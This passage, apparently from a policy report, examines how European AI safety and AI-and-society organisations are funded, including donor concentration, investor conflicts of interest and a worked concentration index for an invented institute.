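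EU programmes also offer public money, but small organisations may struggle to get it. In 2023, groups working on AI and human rights complained about the paperwork for one programme with a minimum grant of €75,000. Funding from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has traditionally gone mostly to research institutions.

Small donors rarely have enough influence to set conditions. GovAI accepts gifts through two online donation platforms, and METR receives money from funds that pool many people's gifts, including one run by the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which protects it from a conflict of interest but rules out many well-paid people who understand its work.

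### The European AI & Society Fund

A separate group of funders supports organisations that work on discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights. Their main joint effort is the European AI & Society Fund, which pools foundations' money and distributes it as grants. The fund's announcement, *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, reports that it raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months. Since 2020 the fund has awarded €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries. Its backers include the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which gave €1 million, and two American funders, the Hewlett Foundation and the Omidyar Group's AI Collaborative.

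The European AI & Society Fund says it supported 60 organisations and 14 individual fellows in 2025, and that more than half of the organisations worked on social or environmental justice. Its *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* describes one programme that awarded €2 million to 15 projects, on subjects including the environmental damage from data centres and the use of AI to profile black and migrant communities. A 2026 programme offered grants of up to €150,000 to groups that want to change how people talk about data centres, jobs and young people's lives.

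Most of the grants are much smaller than those in the table. The European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI* announces two years of renewed funding, an average of about €64,000 per organisation a year. SFF recommended $251,000 for the AI Whistleblower Initiative alone. An organisation with €64,000 can pay for perhaps one employee, so it may struggle to follow a long technical process such as the drafting of the Code of Practice.

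The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) examined the finances of the Fund's grantees. The grantees named 41 philanthropic funders but relied heavily on three: the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Several were worried because some of these foundations were reconsidering their strategies. Many said they would have to cut back or stop their work on AI if the Fund did not renew its grants. The situation may have changed since, but these findings suggest that having many funders does not make an organisation secure.

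### Funders' stakes in AI companies

Some of the people who fund outside checks on AI companies have also invested in those companies. Anthropic announced in May 2021 that Tallinn had led its $124 million investment round and that Moskovitz had taken part. The announcement does not show what either still owned in 2026. If they kept their shares, Anthropic's planned stock market flotation could make those shares much easier to sell.

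An investor in Anthropic might prefer evaluators to find faults at OpenAI, or rules that Anthropic can meet more easily than its rivals. METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, bans donations from company employees, but the ban does not cover investors. In 2025, SFF recommended $548,000 from Tallinn for METR, most of it as a matching pledge. Open Philanthropy's published rules prohibit its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but do not cover the investments of the donors it advises.

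Tallinn's other grants do not seem intended to protect his investment in Anthropic. The same round recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop companies from building superhuman AI. If the institute succeeded, Anthropic's shares would probably lose much of their value. A donor may still be less willing to believe bad news about a company he helped to finance, so disclosure is useful even when his motives appear good.

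In its 2023 review, the European AI & Society Fund wrote that Elon Musk's foundation supplied most of the Future of Life Institute's money, and that policymakers might mistake the institute's opinions for those of civil society as a whole. Musk founded the AI company xAI that year. The institute still gave xAI a failing grade in its index in summer 2026, so a donor's company does not always receive lenient treatment. The evidence is weaker, however, because Musk's foundation was no longer a major donor by then.

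### Measuring dependence

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the results. The same calculation works for an organisation's funders:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

Each *s* is one funder's share of total income. *H* is 1 if all the money comes from one funder and close to 0 if it comes from thousands of small donors. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equally large funders that would produce the same concentration.

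GovAI, METR and Apollo Research don't publish what share of their income comes from each source, so the example below uses an invented policy institute with an income of €2 million.

| Source | Amount | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large foundation | €1,200,000 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Donor fund | €400,000 | 20% | 0.04 |
| Government grant | €200,000 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Small foundation | €100,000 | 5% | 0.0025 |
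| 1,000 small donors | €100,000 | 5% in total | Almost 0 |

The sum is about 0.41, so the institute is as dependent as one with 2.4 equal funders, even though it has more than a thousand. If the large foundation and the donor fund follow the same adviser, they may withdraw together, so it makes more sense to count them as one funder with an 80% share. *H* then rises to about 0.65, equivalent to 1.5 equal funders.

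The institute's reserves determine how long it could survive the loss. If it normally spends all its income and has nine months of spending in reserve, as Apollo Research had in 2024, losing the large foundation would leave 60% of its costs uncovered. The reserves would last 15 months if it cut no spending and found no replacement funding. That would give it time to look for another donor, but it probably could not promise researchers secure jobs.

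The index misses some of what gives a funder influence. A funder that provides 10% of an organisation's income may matter more than its share suggests if other donors copy its decisions. A large grant for general support may leave an organisation freer than a small grant with detailed conditions. The index is still a useful start, and organisations could publish it without naming donors who want to stay anonymous.

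### Whether a few funders narrow the agenda

The European AI & Society Fund's 2023 review linked money from Silicon Valley to the attention that AI's threat to human survival had received. The broader worry about relying on a few donors can be set out in steps:

1. A few funders provide much of the money for AI safety organisations.
2. These funders have similar views about which dangers matter most.
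3. Organisations adapt their work to those views, or get funding only if they already share them.
4. Other sources do not pay for enough work on the subjects left out.

If all four are true, the field studies fewer subjects than it would with more varied funding.

The organisations share funders. In 2025, SFF recommended money from Tallinn for seven of the eleven main European organisations. His share of GovAI's spending was small, and the shares for the other six are not public. All seven would lose some funding if he stopped giving, but it is unclear how many would be in serious trouble.

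The funders' views are probably similar in some respects. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% of that round's money went to AI. Tallinn also gives applicants guidance on his priorities and decides how much to rely on each recommender. The recommenders still disagreed a good deal within those limits. The freedom panel provided $689,000 of the Prague group's $706,000. The group's work on the gradual loss of human influence is unusual in the field, and a company would have little commercial reason to pay for it.

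It is much harder to establish whether organisations change their work to please funders. In 2023, the Fund's grantees were anxious about discussing their finances openly because they feared it would hurt their chances of getting grants, but this doesn't show that they altered their research or their demands. General support also makes direct interference less likely, since the funder doesn't approve each project.

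Funders' choices could narrow the field even if no organisation changed its views to please a donor. Apollo Research used its startup grant to hire a team, but a founder whose idea doesn't appeal to the main funders may have to give up before publishing anything. Nobody can compare the existing organisations with those that never started. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could help by publishing the subjects of rejected applications, without the applicants' names.

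The European AI & Society Fund and public programmes pay for some of the work that safety funders leave out, including work on discrimination and the effects of AI on workers. Their grants are small, so these subjects still receive much less than those the safety funders support. There may still be no obvious funder for work that connects the two groups' concerns, such as a study of whether evaluators who test a model for sabotage could use the same access to check it for discrimination.

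Depending on large donors carries risks, although there is good reason to value their support. Their defenders can argue that many of these organisations would not exist without them, and that AI companies would be the most likely alternative source of money. Matching pledges, state grants and longer commitments could reduce the dependence without anyone giving less. On present evidence, concentrated funding seems more likely to affect which organisations exist than what they conclude.
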